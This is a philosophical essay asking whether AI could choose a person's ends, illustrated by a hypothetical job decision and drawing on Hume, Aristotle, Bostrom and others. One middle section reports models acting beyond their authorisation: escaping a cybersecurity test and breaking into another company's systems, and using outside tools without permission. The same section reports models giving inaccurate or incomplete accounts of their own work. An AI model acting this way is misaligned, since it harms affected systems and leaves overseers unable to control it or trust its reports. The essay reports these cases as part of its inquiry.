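A game from Legg and Hutter shows how much the best policy depends on $R$. Someone tosses two fair 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many will land heads (0, 1 or 2). A player who guesses right keeps both coins. One head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is always to guess 1, which earns 50 cents a round on average. If only the reward changes, so that the player gets a dollar for every wrong guess instead, guessing 1 still earns 50 cents on average, but guessing 0 or 2 earns 75. The best policy under the first rule is now the worst, so a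 player who knew everything about the coins but not the payout couldn't tell which guess to make.

In practice, designers choose $R$ by scoring several candidates. A taxi company might train one car to make short trips and another to make smooth ones, and keep whichever reward function gets better ratings from passengers. Passenger ratings are then the standard, and somebody decided that they matter more than, say, how cyclists feel about the car. If the company defends that decision with another score, somebody had to choose that score too. This ends only when someone accepts a standard that they did not get from another score.

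Ana's own reasons have to stop somewhere too, as a chess player's stop at checkmate, so this weakness isn't unique to machines. But the regress does show that optimisation cannot supply the first standard, however powerful the optimiser, though some other kind of reasoning might.

### Ana's weights

Suppose Ana scores each option from 0 to 10 on what she cares about most.

| | Family | Work | Pay |
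|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Leaving | 3 | 9 | 7 |

To combine the scores she needs weights. If family counts for 0.5, work for 0.3 and pay for 0.2, then

$$\text{staying} = 0.5 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 5 = 7.0$$
$$\text{leaving} = 0.5 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 7 = 5.6$$

and she should stay. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, staying gets 5.8, leaving gets 7.2, and she should go. A child could do the arithmetic. The weights are what Ana has to decide.

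An AI system could still help. It could supply facts such as the tax rate abroad, and it could calculate the weights at which the answer changes. If she keeps the weight on pay at 0.2, for example, staying scores higher whenever the weight on family is above 0.36. This is useful because she may be sure that family matters more to her than that without being able to give an exact figure. If she isn't sure, the system can't look up the answer as it could look up the tax rate.

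Like the weights, the scores in the table involve judgement. Ana gave leaving a 3 for family. If she decided that long summer visits and a call every evening deserve a 6, leaving would win under the first set of weights too, by 7.1 to 7.0. How often she could visit is a question of fact, but how much a visit is worth compared with living nearby is not obviously one. Adding up the scores is also a choice, because it lets enough money make up for any amount of missed time. Ana might think she owes her parents some minimum amount of time, whatever the salary.

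The formulas that beat Meehl's clinicians also used weights, but a statistician can find those by fitting them to records of who actually relapsed. For Ana, the records would need a column for how well each life turned out. Someone would have to choose what to put in it, such as income or how satisfied people said they were ten years later, and that choice would already settle her question.

A defender of Premise 3 could reply that Ana already has weights, even if she can't state them, and that a good enough system could work them out from what she has said and done. The weights would then be facts about Ana, which the system might know better than she does. This is a serious possibility, but it makes Premise 3 depend on her having definite weights before she decides. People in her position often say they are trying to make up their minds, which sounds more like settling the weights than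 discovering them.

### Plato's measurement and Aristotle's reply

Ana would not need weights if everything she cared about could be measured in a single unit. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates proposes measuring by pleasure and pain. He argues that if our lives depended on choosing correctly between larger and smaller amounts, knowledge of measurement would save us. He then says that our lives do depend on choosing correctly between greater and lesser, nearer and more distant pleasures and pains, and concludes that living well takes skill in measuring.

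If Socrates is right that pleasure and pain are the unit for comparing lives, Premise 3 is plausible. Ana would only have to forecast which life contains more pleasure and less pain. People are bad at such forecasts, partly because near pleasures look bigger than distant ones, and a machine might well be better at them.

But there probably isn't only one unit, and it isn't clear that Plato thought there was. In a paper on the dialogue, Richardson describes a "probably interminable" debate among scholars about whether Plato meant Socrates to be sincere about pleasure. He adds that nearly all of them take the theory to offer pleasure as a single uniform measure. Ana has a simpler objection. Her parents are going to get ill, so some of her time with them will be miserable, and she wants to be there for that too. A measure of pleasure would count those months against staying.

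In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle denies that living well is a craft. He separates making from acting and says that skill belongs to making. A shipbuilder produces a ship, which exists apart from the work of building it. Reeve explains in the notes to his translation that building is an "incomplete activity" because the builder doesn't do it for its own sake. Acting well has no separate product, since its goal is the good action itself.

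This bears on the phrase "whoever produces them" in Premise 3. When all that matters is getting a ship, it makes no difference whether a person or a robot builds it, so the better builder should get the job. But if it matters that Ana looks after her parents, a robot can't replace her, because even if it cared for them well, she wouldn't be the one doing it. Some of what Ana wants is like the ship. For example, her salary pays the rent however she got the job. Other things she wants depend on her doing them herself, so nobody can do them in her place.

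A defender can answer that the AI would only make the choice and Ana would still do the caring. This is harder to accept on Aristotle's account in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where choice comes from desire together with reasoning towards an end, and can't exist without character. If Ana stays only because a machine told her to, her action looks the same from outside, but on his view it lacks part of what would make it good.

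His distinction doesn't show that lives can't be scored, though. Judges score a gymnast's routine to a fraction of a point, although it leaves no product behind. Aristotle also holds that there is truth in practical matters, which he describes as truth in agreement with right desire. So he accepts that some choices are better than others, but he also thinks it matters who makes them.

### Is everything a person does a task?

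The same disagreement arose at a machine learning conference in September 2023, when Vallor put her question about "superhuman" AI to Yoshua Bengio. According to her account, the only one used here, he interrupted to ask whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. He then asked why a silicon machine couldn't perform any computation that a brain performs. Later in the session, he returned to her question in a more conciliatory tone.

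Vallor traces the dispute to a definition on Bengio's website, which describes superhuman AI as AI that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". She asks what counts as a task, and whether everything a human being does is one. Playing with your child and making a work of art both take intelligence, but she says anyone who treats them as a search for the most efficient solution is "doing it wrong".

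Bengio's reply, as she reports it, doesn't answer this. Even if the brain is a computer and silicon can do everything it does, it doesn't follow that playing with a child has a standard of success that someone could fix beforehand. A father playing with toy bricks on the floor may not be trying to maximise anything, even if his brain is computing the whole time.

Vallor also criticises OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, which refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". She thinks it leaves out whatever has no market price. Ana's case supports this criticism. A system that met OpenAI's definition might be better than Ana at both nursing and research, but she could not work out from that alone which job to take.

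But Vallor's own phrase suggests that these activities have some standard. If a parent can do it wrong, there are better and worse ways to play with a child. Her objection applies to standards that measure efficiency or market value. It doesn't settle whether a machine could meet a richer one.

### What does a judge know?

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, recalls in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that John McCarthy asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer. McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, answered "nothing", and so thought it reasonable to try to build machines that decide legal cases.

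Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* reports that Weizenbaum called the idea of a computer as judge or therapist "a monstrous obscenity". Yet Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, quotes a passage in which he concedes that computers can make judicial decisions and may even get some right, but always on a basis that no human being should accept. This is mostly an objection to Premise 4, because he is saying that people ought not to hand such decisions over even when the answers are correct.

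Weizenbaum also had an argument about knowledge. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he wrote that he saw no limit in principle to how intelligent a computer could become. But he argued that people learn about life by growing up among other people, and a computer would have to learn in some other way, so its intelligence would always be alien to a certain range of human affairs.

McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, offered people who are both deaf and blind as a counterexample. Their experiences are very different from everyone else's, but those who overcome the handicap arrive at a surprisingly similar view of the world. The example shows that understanding can survive the loss of a lot of input. It is weaker as an argument about computers, because a deaf and blind person still has a body and a family, and will die. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply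 to Weizenbaum*, set no limit on what a program might learn about human beings. He thought it might come to know more about us than we do, just as we know more about dogs than dogs know about themselves. He admitted that this was "just an opinion" and that he didn't think the problem was ready for anyone to attack.

McCarthy's side of the argument about what a computer could be told looks much stronger now than it did then. Companies have trained language models on an enormous amount of writing about law, families and regret. It has become harder to identify anything that a judge or a wise friend knows but nobody has ever put into words.

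Ana may not lack knowledge, however. The law article *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* assumes that the law already determines the answer to every case, even the hardest, and that someone has found the algorithm for it. It then asks what people would lose if computers gave the verdicts. The assumption supplies the standard of success, and it isn't absurd in law, where statutes and precedents exist before a case comes to court. But no statute determines how much Ana's parents should count against her research. If she hasn't decided that yet, the computer isn't missing information that she has.

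Weizenbaum separated deciding from choosing, according to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of his book. Deciding is computation, which someone can program, while choosing is a product of judgement. Getting from the weights to 7.0 and 5.6 is deciding, and settling the weights is choosing. The distinction describes Ana's problem well, but it doesn't show that a machine could never choose. Weizenbaum was less helpful when he wrote that people who know who and what they are don't need to ask what they should do. McCarthy found "what should I do" and "what do I want to do" more fruitful questions. Ana would probably agree, since she is stuck because she knows she is both a daughter and a researcher.

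### A standard that nobody can write down

The best defence of Premise 3 starts from the fact that people judge how lives have gone. A man who lost his savings, drove off his friends and now wishes he had quit gambling at thirty has lived worse than he could have, and hardly anyone would call that a matter of taste. Protagoras, Socrates's opponent in the dialogue, readily agrees that someone living in distress and anguish would not be living well. If such judgements can be right, some standard makes them right, even if nobody can write it down.

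Two of the critics' own points support this defence. Vallor thinks that people can play with their children in the wrong way. Berry warns in *The Limits of Computation* that people who confuse calculation with rational thinking end up treating anything they can't reduce to a number as an illusion. His warning is for those who want to score everything, but it applies equally to a critic who argues that no life is better than another because nobody can put a number on a life.

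The defender can add that AI no longer needs a written standard. Nobody managed to write down a rule for recognizing cats in photographs, but AI systems learned to recognize them from many photographs that people had labelled. Perhaps a system could learn what a good life is in the same way, from people's judgments of lives.

I think the defence succeeds in some cases. Suppose someone offers Ana a third job that scores 2 for family, 4 for work and 4 for pay. It is worse than both of the others on every count, so it gets the lowest total whatever positive weights she uses, and an AI system that talked her out of it would be giving good advice. Many bad decisions may be like this, and a system could do a lot of good just by steering people away from them, without knowing anybody's weights.

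The defence is much weaker for the choice Ana faces. A standard can rule out the gambler's life and the third job without ranking the two lives that remain, and perhaps neither is better. Learning from examples doesn't solve this problem. People who label photographs of cats nearly always agree, and the label doesn't depend on who owns the cat. But some people would say Ana should stay, and others that she should go. They would disagree partly about facts, such as how ill her parents are, and partly because they give different weights to family and work in their own lives. A system trained on their answers would learn some average of those weights. It might predict very accurately what most people would tell her to do, but she could reasonably object that this doesn't establish what she should do.

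She could also be wrong about her weights. If she gave pay a weight of 0.95 after a bad month with her landlord, her friends would tell her she was making a mistake, and they would probably be right. To convince her, they would have to talk about what money is for and what she would give up to get it, because simply proposing other weights would give her no reason to prefer theirs to her own.

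## Can reasoning tell us what to aim at, or only how to get there?

When Ana's friends talk with her about what money is for, they seem to be reasoning about her goals, not only about how to reach them. But the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone can't give us goals. If he was right, an AI system could reason better than anyone alive and still have no authority over what Ana should live for.

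### Hume's argument

Hume uses "passion" broadly, for anger, affection and anything else that moves a person to act, and "reason" narrowly, for working out what is true. He distinguishes two kinds of reasoning. We use one to trace relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and the other to learn from experience what causes what. Neither kind moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts. If he didn't care about paying them, or about anything else the money could do, the total would make no difference to him.

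Hume concludes that reason can't hold a desire back either. Only an opposing impulse could do that, and he has just argued that reason doesn't produce impulses. This leads to his best-known sentence, that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". The "ought" is odd in an argument about what reason can do. G. J. Mattey, in university notes on the passage, suggests that Hume may mean only that we ought to regard reason in this way.

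Hume's other argument is that a desire can't be false. A belief can be false because it represents the world, but Hume says his anger doesn't represent anything, any more than his being thirsty or over five feet tall does. He says people call a desire unreasonable only when it depends on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when someone acts on it by means that won't work. Even then, the mistake is in the judgement, not the desire. So he concludes that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched is making no mistake of reasoning.

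This still leaves AI plenty to do. Suppose Ana wants the job abroad partly because she expects to choose her own research topics. If a system reads the contract and finds that the head of the laboratory chooses them, some of her desire may go away, just as Hume says he would stop longing for a fruit once convinced that it didn't taste good. Or suppose she leans towards the nursing job because she wants to spend evenings with her parents, and the system points out that she would be working most evenings. Corrections like these could reverse her decision. But if Ana has all the facts right and still wants discoveries more than evenings at home, then on Hume's view she has made no mistake that anyone could correct.

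He also explains why people feel that reason does more than this. Some desires, such as kindness to children and the love of life, are usually so calm that people mistake them for conclusions of reason. A friend who calls the better-paid job "the sensible choice" may be expressing a calm wish for security. Advice from an AI system might be especially easy to mistake for a conclusion of reason, because it arrives in the same even tone whatever the system recommends.

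The argument is weakest in its comparison with thirst and height. Ana can ask whether being a good daughter is worth what she gives up for it, which isn't a question people ask about being tall. Wanting something often involves thinking it is worth having, and that thought may be wrong. Hume could answer that when Ana asks whether an end is worth having, she is only checking it against other things she wants. Both sides agree that she is making this check, but they disagree about whether there is anything else for her to get right.

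### Very intelligent, but aiming at what?

Nick Bostrom's 2003 essay supplied the general form of the argument for delegating decisions to AI, but his book *Superintelligence* (2014) defends a claim that counts against it. He argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a system could be enormously intelligent and use all of that skill to make paperclips.

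This resembles Hume's view, but it is a claim about which minds could exist, so it could be true even if Hume was wrong. Even if some ends really are better than others, a machine might know that a universe of paperclips is worthless and go on making them, much as people who know smoking is harmful go on smoking. The claim is also only about what is possible "in principle". Developers train their systems on human writing and then reward them for being helpful, so the goals of actual systems are unlikely to look like a random draw from all possible goals.

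Bostrom's claim separates two questions Ana might ask about an adviser, namely whether it knows what would be good for her and whether it is trying to bring that about. Evidence that the adviser is intelligent is relevant to the first question, if there is anything to know, but does not settle the second.

OpenAI ran into a practical version of this in September 2026, when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says the model had improved on "model laziness", or leaving tasks unfinished, but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission,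 sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, and at times gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping a model within its limits with letting it push through obstacles.

More capable models don't always behave worse, though. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a very hard or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model that came before 6.1, reports that Astra did so in 0 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the results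 count against the idea that more capable models must overreach more.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched the shelved model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's assessment that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests (tests of whether a model does what people intend), but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

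GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have pursued the goals its users gave it too hard, which doesn't show that it had a strange final goal. It behaved like an assistant who accepts one of the two jobs for Ana when she asked only for a comparison. But its behavior does show that getting better at finishing tasks is different from respecting the limits of what a person has handed over. An adviser on how to live would have to be good at both.

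### Making an end specific

Aristotle wrote that a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, only about how. Several twentieth-century philosophers, including Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson, argued that people deliberate about ends as well. Wiggins pointed out that the hard part is often deciding what would count as achieving a vague end, rather than finding a means to a clear one.

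Ana wants to be a good daughter for its own sake, so this is an end. But neither she nor a computer could work out the most efficient way to achieve it until she has said what being a good daughter consists in. It could mean living close by, being there when her parents are ill, making sure they have proper care, or knowing them well enough to notice when something is wrong.

Ana can test these against people she knows. Suppose her aunt lived next door to Ana's grandmother for twenty years, resented it and let everyone know. Nobody thought her a good daughter, so living close by isn't enough. Suppose also that a neighbour's son works overseas, rings his father most nights and took three months off when the old man had a stroke. Ana thinks he is a very good son, so living close by isn't necessary either. The son showed something like attention, which the aunt lacked, and Ana now has a better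 idea of what she was after.

Then she compares the candidates with the other things she cares about. If being a good daughter means seeing her parents every week, she can't take the research post. If it means being there for serious illness and keeping in close touch otherwise, perhaps she can. She could easily fool herself here, because the second version lets her go. To check, she can ask herself whether she would have accepted that version before the offer arrived. She can also try it out on her parents, who might hate the idea of her giving up research for them, or might say that she has badly underestimated how lonely they are.

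Suppose she settles on being with them through any serious illness and talking often enough to know how they really are. Questions about means arise only now, such as how long the flight takes and whether the laboratory allows unpaid leave. The answers can lead her to reconsider her aim again. If the laboratory allows no leave, she may have to choose between the post and this version of the aim, or look for another version she can honestly accept. She may also notice that "discovering something nobody knew" was just as vague, and that a hospital near her parents runs research she could join.

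A follower of Hume can say that at every step Ana was only finding out what would satisfy desires she had from the beginning, since she already wanted her parents not to be lonely and already admired the neighbour's son. This is plausible for some of the steps. It is less plausible where the vague end fits several specific versions equally well and Ana has to settle on one, because she had no earlier desire for that version to discover. Yet her choice isn't random, since she can give reasons for it, her parents can object to them, and she may come to think she was wrong.

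AI could help with much of this by suggesting versions that hadn't occurred to her, supplying cases from thousands of other families, and reminding her that in March she said something quite different about her aunt. It might also be better at catching self-deception, since it has no wish to live abroad, although a system that aims to please her could instead help her rationalise. A version that her parents would hate, or that she couldn't keep to, is plainly a poor choice whoever proposes it. So "better at choosing ends" has a fairly clear meaning here, and AI might be better at it than Ana.

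The AI couldn't so easily take over the moment when Ana reads a version and thinks, yes, that is what I meant, or that is what I'm prepared to live by. It might predict her reaction, but if she would react the same way to several versions, the prediction doesn't single one out. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, go further. They find it plausible that exercising some skills is essential to a flourishing life, and they hold that someone who never reasoned about their own ends, because an AI did it for them, "would not thereby be made any better off". They assert this more than they argue for it, in a short passage on doctors losing skills within a broad survey of AI in medicine. Their example is a person who never does the reasoning, so it is not an objection to Ana arguing with a machine.

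### If some ends really are better

Whether AI could be better than people at choosing ends in general depends on what makes an end good. Philosophers disagree about this, and a machine would need quite different abilities depending on the answer.

According to moral realism, some claims about what is good or right are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. On this view, being better at choosing ends means having more true beliefs about which ends are worth pursuing, and acting on them. Premise 3 is easiest to defend if moral realism is true, because the standard for choosing well exists before anyone attempts the task, even if nobody can state it in full.

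An AI would have to be good at moral inquiry. Philosophers mostly do this by comparing general principles with their judgements about particular cases, and adjusting one or the other until they fit. A machine could compare a principle with far more cases than any person could, without getting tired or defensive. But the judgements it starts from are human ones. If nearly everyone whose writing it learned from shared a blind spot, more processing might only make it repeat the error more consistently. A defender can reply that people have overcome blind spots before by noticing that their judgements conflicted, and that machines may excel at this.

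Even if realism is right and there are moral truths about cruelty and honesty, there may be no truth about which of two decent jobs Ana should take. Realism is also compatible with Bostrom's point about goals, so an AI could have access to every moral truth without aiming to follow any of them.

### What Ana would want if she knew everything

A second view connects what is good for a person more closely to that person. In the version the philosopher Peter Railton defended, Ana's good is what she would want herself to want if she had full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and made no mistakes in reasoning. The definition uses "want" twice because the fully informed Ana acts as an ideal adviser to the actual Ana, who knows much less. The fully informed Ana's wishes for herself would be a poor guide, since she wouldn't need to learn anything about the laboratory.

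On this view, an AI could be better than Ana at choosing her ends, because it could be better than she is at predicting what her ideal adviser would recommend. It would need to be good at psychology and at imagining in detail how each life would go, but it wouldn't need any moral philosophy. The view also partly reconciles Premise 3 with Hume. Nobody has to show that a desire is false, because what is good for Ana becomes a complicated fact about what she would want. In 2003 Bostrom made a proposal with the same structure, that people ask a superintelligence how they would have rated an outcome after much longer thought.

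David Sobel doubted that anyone could be "fully" informed in this way, which would require knowing from the inside what very different lives are like and then comparing them. The ideal Ana must know how it feels to have spent thirty years near her parents without ever seriously wondering about research, and how it feels to have spent them abroad, absorbed in it. It is hard to see how one person could hold both in mind, because part of what the first life is like is not having the second to compare it with. Perhaps she could live through one, forget it, live through the other, and recover both sets of memories at the end. But then she would be comparing memories of lives, and she would have an extremely unusual history herself.

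Connie Rosati asked why that person's opinion should matter to Ana. Someone able to take in all that information might have a very different character, and might be bored by anything as small as a Sunday lunch with two elderly people. If she advised Ana to skip the lunches, Ana could fairly object that the advice came from someone who had become a stranger to her.

These objections weaken the definition more than they weaken ordinary advice. Ana can take seriously what she would think after a month in the laboratory, or after a frank talk with her parents' doctor, even without a complete ideal self. A small, recognisable improvement in what she knows gives her opinion more weight, and an AI could often tell her what her better-informed opinion would probably be. When a decision is close, though, the answer may depend on which improvements come first and how far they go.

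### If values depend on the person who has them

Constructivists take a middle position, on which there are right and wrong answers about what a person has reason to do, but only from the standpoint of somebody who already values things. In Sharon Street's version, Ana has reason to do whatever follows from her own values together with the facts. She can be badly wrong about this, because people often miss what follows from their own values. But nothing guarantees that everybody's values support the same conclusions, and Street accepts that a perfectly consistent tyrant who valued only cruelty would have no reason to stop being cruel.

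To be better than Ana at choosing ends, an AI would then have to know what she cares about, know the facts, and be very good at spotting inconsistencies. Its own view of the good life would be irrelevant, and so would everyone else's. If Ana's values didn't settle the choice between the two jobs, the AI couldn't choose better than she could.

Christine Korsgaard's version, which draws on Immanuel Kant, is more demanding. She argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value their own humanity, and that consistency then requires them to value everybody else's. This gives all of us some ends, whether or not we started with them. A machine might be better than Ana at detecting when she has begun to treat her parents as a problem to manage. But Korsgaard also thinks that people get most of their particular reasons from their practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves,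 such as "daughter" and "researcher" for Ana. On this account, these identities give Ana reasons because she endorses them when she reflects. A system could show her that she is neglecting one of them, but it couldn't endorse them for her, and without her endorsement the reasons wouldn't be hers.

### Bostrom's case for deference

Bostrom also makes the most general case for trusting an AI's view of ends. In *Superintelligence*, he proposes a principle of epistemic deference: on most topics, a superintelligence's beliefs would be more likely than ours to be true, so we should defer to its opinion wherever feasible. He applies this to the choice of the superintelligence's own goals. Its makers could try to have it pursue whatever they ought to want and let it work out the details, rather than give it a list of values that may contain our mistakes.

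The reasoning is sound where it applies. Suppose a question has a correct yes-or-no answer, that the system gets such questions right 95 per cent of the time and Ana 70 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If they disagree, one of them must be right, and the probability that it is the system is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.30}{0.95 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.70} \approx 0.89$$

Without further information, she would be unwise to rely on her own judgment. This calculation applies equally to questions about tax law and ethics, provided they have correct answers. Someone who would defer about tax but never about ethics has to explain why the two differ.

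The calculation, however, requires a success rate, and it is far from clear how anyone would measure one for questions about ends. It also requires the system's sincere opinion, which may not be what the system tells Ana. And the 95 per cent is meaningful only if there is a correct answer. Realists and Railton can say there is one. Street can say so only if Ana's values settle the matter; if they don't, the calculation can't be done. Bostrom's principle is also only about belief, so even where it applies, Ana would still have to decide whether to go.

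### Handing over to reflective machines

A more recent argument tries to proceed without first settling whether realism is true. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, an essay in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humanity should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions. The writer wants these systems to study moral questions and change their own values when they find good reasons to, rather than simply preserve present human values.

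The case for handing decisions over to machines rests on three expected advantages. Developers can try to make a machine virtuous, whereas evolution produced us without that aim. Machines will be far more intelligent than people. And if technology starts to change very fast, some decisions will be needed faster than people can make them. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over such systems to giving a complete beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison works if both parties want the same thing. Carlsen and the beginner both want checkmate, but people and machines that revise their own values may come to want different things.

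The essay sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions:

- **Alignment:** there is strong evidence that the systems are not hiding other motives, either from how they behave when they could get away with misbehaving or from research into their inner workings.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** they care about finding moral truths and sometimes reach views that no human holds. Professional philosophers could judge whether they are better than the best people in the field.
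- **No lock-in:** they remain willing to change their values.
- **Coherence:** their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, which Bentham's Bulldog says is not yet true of current systems.
- **Intelligence:** they are clever enough for whatever decisions people give them, and vastly cleverer than people before they get most of them.
- **Testing:** they have already done well with lower stakes, such as running a company, and there has been a period in which people made the big decisions in consultation with them.

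These conditions answer several of the worries above, and no existing system meets them. They also concern public decisions much more than private ones. Bentham's Bulldog has in mind law, the resources of outer space, the suffering of wild animals and the treatment of digital minds (conscious computer programs, if there can be any), and even suggests a deal in which people keep the solar system to run as they like. One reader, commenting on Forethought's site, points out that power over society differs from control of one's own life, and that people might live more freely under a benevolent machine ruler than they do now. Ana could still choose her own job in a state that AI governed.

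The distinction matters because much of the argument depends on harm to others. Bentham's Bulldog thinks advice won't be enough, because people who learn that something they do is wrong usually keep doing it. When the victims are animals or digital minds, that is a serious reason to take the decision away from those people. But if Ana ignores good advice about her career, much of the harm falls on her.

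### Does it work whether or not realism is true?

If there are moral truths, reflective machines would have the best chance of finding them, and Bentham's Bulldog argues that missing them would be disastrous. For example, philosophers dispute whether a population is better simply for containing more total welfare, or whether an extra life improves it only if that life goes well enough. A future that is ideal on one theory might realise about 1 per cent of the possible value on the other, or even be bad. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future built on a compromise between theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best one, and that an unguided future would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise.

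One objection is that the truths about what to aim at might be alien to us, and we might not care about them. Bentham's Bulldog replies with the example of someone about to drink poison unknowingly. They already have a reason not to drink it, because they wouldn't want to if they knew more. In the same way, Bentham's Bulldog argues, if some things are objectively worth caring about, our better-informed selves would care about them, and so should we.

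The poison example doesn't fully support the argument. According to an AI-generated critique that another reader posted in the comments, learning about the poison doesn't change the drinker's end. They wanted to stay alive all along, so this is one of the two kinds of mistake that Hume allowed. Moral reflection might give Ana entirely new ends, for example by convincing her to give up both jobs and devote her life to insects. To say that she has a reason to do this now, we have to assume that the new ends would be better. If moral realism is true, Bentham's Bulldog can assume this, since they think idealised selves care about good things because those things are good. But then the argument depends on the truth of the moral claim, and the poison example adds little.

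Another comment describes a tension between the essay's conditions. Suppose people first make sure that a system is aligned with human values, and the system then discovers that those values are wrong. If it changes its mind, it seems to have stopped being aligned, and if it doesn't, it has locked in an error. The natural reply is to align it with an aim, such as finding out what is right and doing it, rather than with a list of values. Bentham's Bulldog quotes a similar approach from Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models. Anthropic hopes that Claude will follow a true universal ethics if there is one; failing that, whatever consensus humanity's moral traditions would grow into; and failing that, the ideals in the document itself. This relieves the tension, but people would be handing power to a system without knowing what values it will adopt.

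If there are no moral truths to find, the machines would look for a compromise instead. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a parliament of moral theories, with seats in proportion to the views people would hold after ideal reflection. Suppose half of humanity would end up favouring the greatest total welfare, 30 per cent a view that gives us no duty to create extra happy people, and 20 per cent the view that extra lives must pass some threshold. The three views would get seats in those proportions. An AI that was "better at choosing ends" would then be better at predicting what people would believe after reflection and at finding deals that all the parties like.

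This is a real skill, and machines might well be better at it than politicians. The forecast may be harder than the essay allows. One reader says that the data on what billions of people value doesn't exist, and that others keep wrongly telling him why he voted for Brexit. The bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as "ideal" reflection. Whether people end up in the first party or the third may depend on which arguments they hear first, how long they think, and whether they care more about consistency or about their immediate reactions to cases. If there are no moral truths, machines can't discover which of these ways of reflecting is the ideal one, so somebody has to choose it.

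Bentham's Bulldog answers part of this worry with a dilemma about consistency. If you think your values ought to be consistent, you should welcome machines that make them so, and if you don't, you should expect machines that are good at philosophy to see that consistency doesn't matter. But most people are somewhere in between. They would like their values to be consistent, but wouldn't give up everything else they care about to make them so, and reflection alone may not settle how much they should give up either.

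The parliament can also represent one person's competing values. If 60 of the 100 seats in Ana's parliament belong to her family and 40 to her work, a simple vote sends her to the nursing job, and the work side gets nothing. A good negotiator might find a better deal, perhaps two years abroad followed by a post near her parents, and an AI could be that negotiator. But to judge whether the deal is fair to both sides, the AI would need to know how many seats each has, and Ana hasn't decided that yet.

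## Could an AI know what a person wants better than that person does?

Even if Ana can't say how much family and work matter to her, a system might learn it from ten years of her messages, purchases and searches, so it wouldn't have to invent goals for her. Harari expects people to hand over authority partly because algorithms will come to know them better than they know themselves.

"Knowing Ana better" could mean predicting how she will feel, what will happen to her, or what she will do. It could also mean knowing what she wants, and an AI could make all three predictions well without knowing that.

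### How well do people predict their own feelings?

The system may not have to be very good to beat Ana here. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied how people predict their own future feelings, which they called affective forecasting. People can usually tell whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant. *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* gives the example of eating sushi. But people tend to overestimate how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last, which psychologists call the impact bias. *Time heals all wounds?* describes research in which people expected to feel more strongly than they did about their grades, pregnancy tests and diets. The usual explanation is that people remember extreme cases most easily, so someone imagining a break-up thinks of the worst one.

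People's errors in predicting their feelings can be fairly modest. In an experiment in *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, participants made offers and predicted how they would feel if the other side accepted or refused. On average, they predicted that their pleasure would be 6.94 and it was 6.34, and they predicted that their displeasure would be 6.01 and it was 5.52. Errors like these would mislead Ana only if they were bigger for one job than for the other. If she overestimates how much she would miss her parents if she moved abroad, and equally overestimates how much she would miss research if she stayed home, she will still rank the two jobs correctly.

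Later work has complicated this finding. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* reports that some studies find people underestimate their feelings, while others find they predict them accurately. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* summarises a more damaging criticism by Levine and colleagues, who argue that much of the bias comes from the questionnaires. On their account, people predict quite well how they will feel about an event, but researchers then compare that prediction with how people feel in general.

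Suppose Ana predicts that she will be miserable about leaving her parents. Six months later a researcher asks how happy she is, and she says "fairly happy", because she has been thinking about the laboratory all day. If the researcher had asked about her parents, she might have said "miserable", as she predicted. Psychologists still disagree about how much of the bias this difference between the questions explains. It matters which feeling Ana wanted to know about. She probably does exaggerate how much the move will affect her mood on an ordinary Tuesday, but she may already know how she will feel about having left.

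An AI would probably have the biggest advantage with unfamiliar events. In a small virtual-reality experiment, *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases* found that people were better at predicting how strongly an event would stir them if they encountered such events often. Ana has never moved abroad, but an AI could draw on reports from thousands of people who have. It would still have to work out which of them she resembles, which requires being good at predicting individual lives.

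### How well can anyone predict a life?

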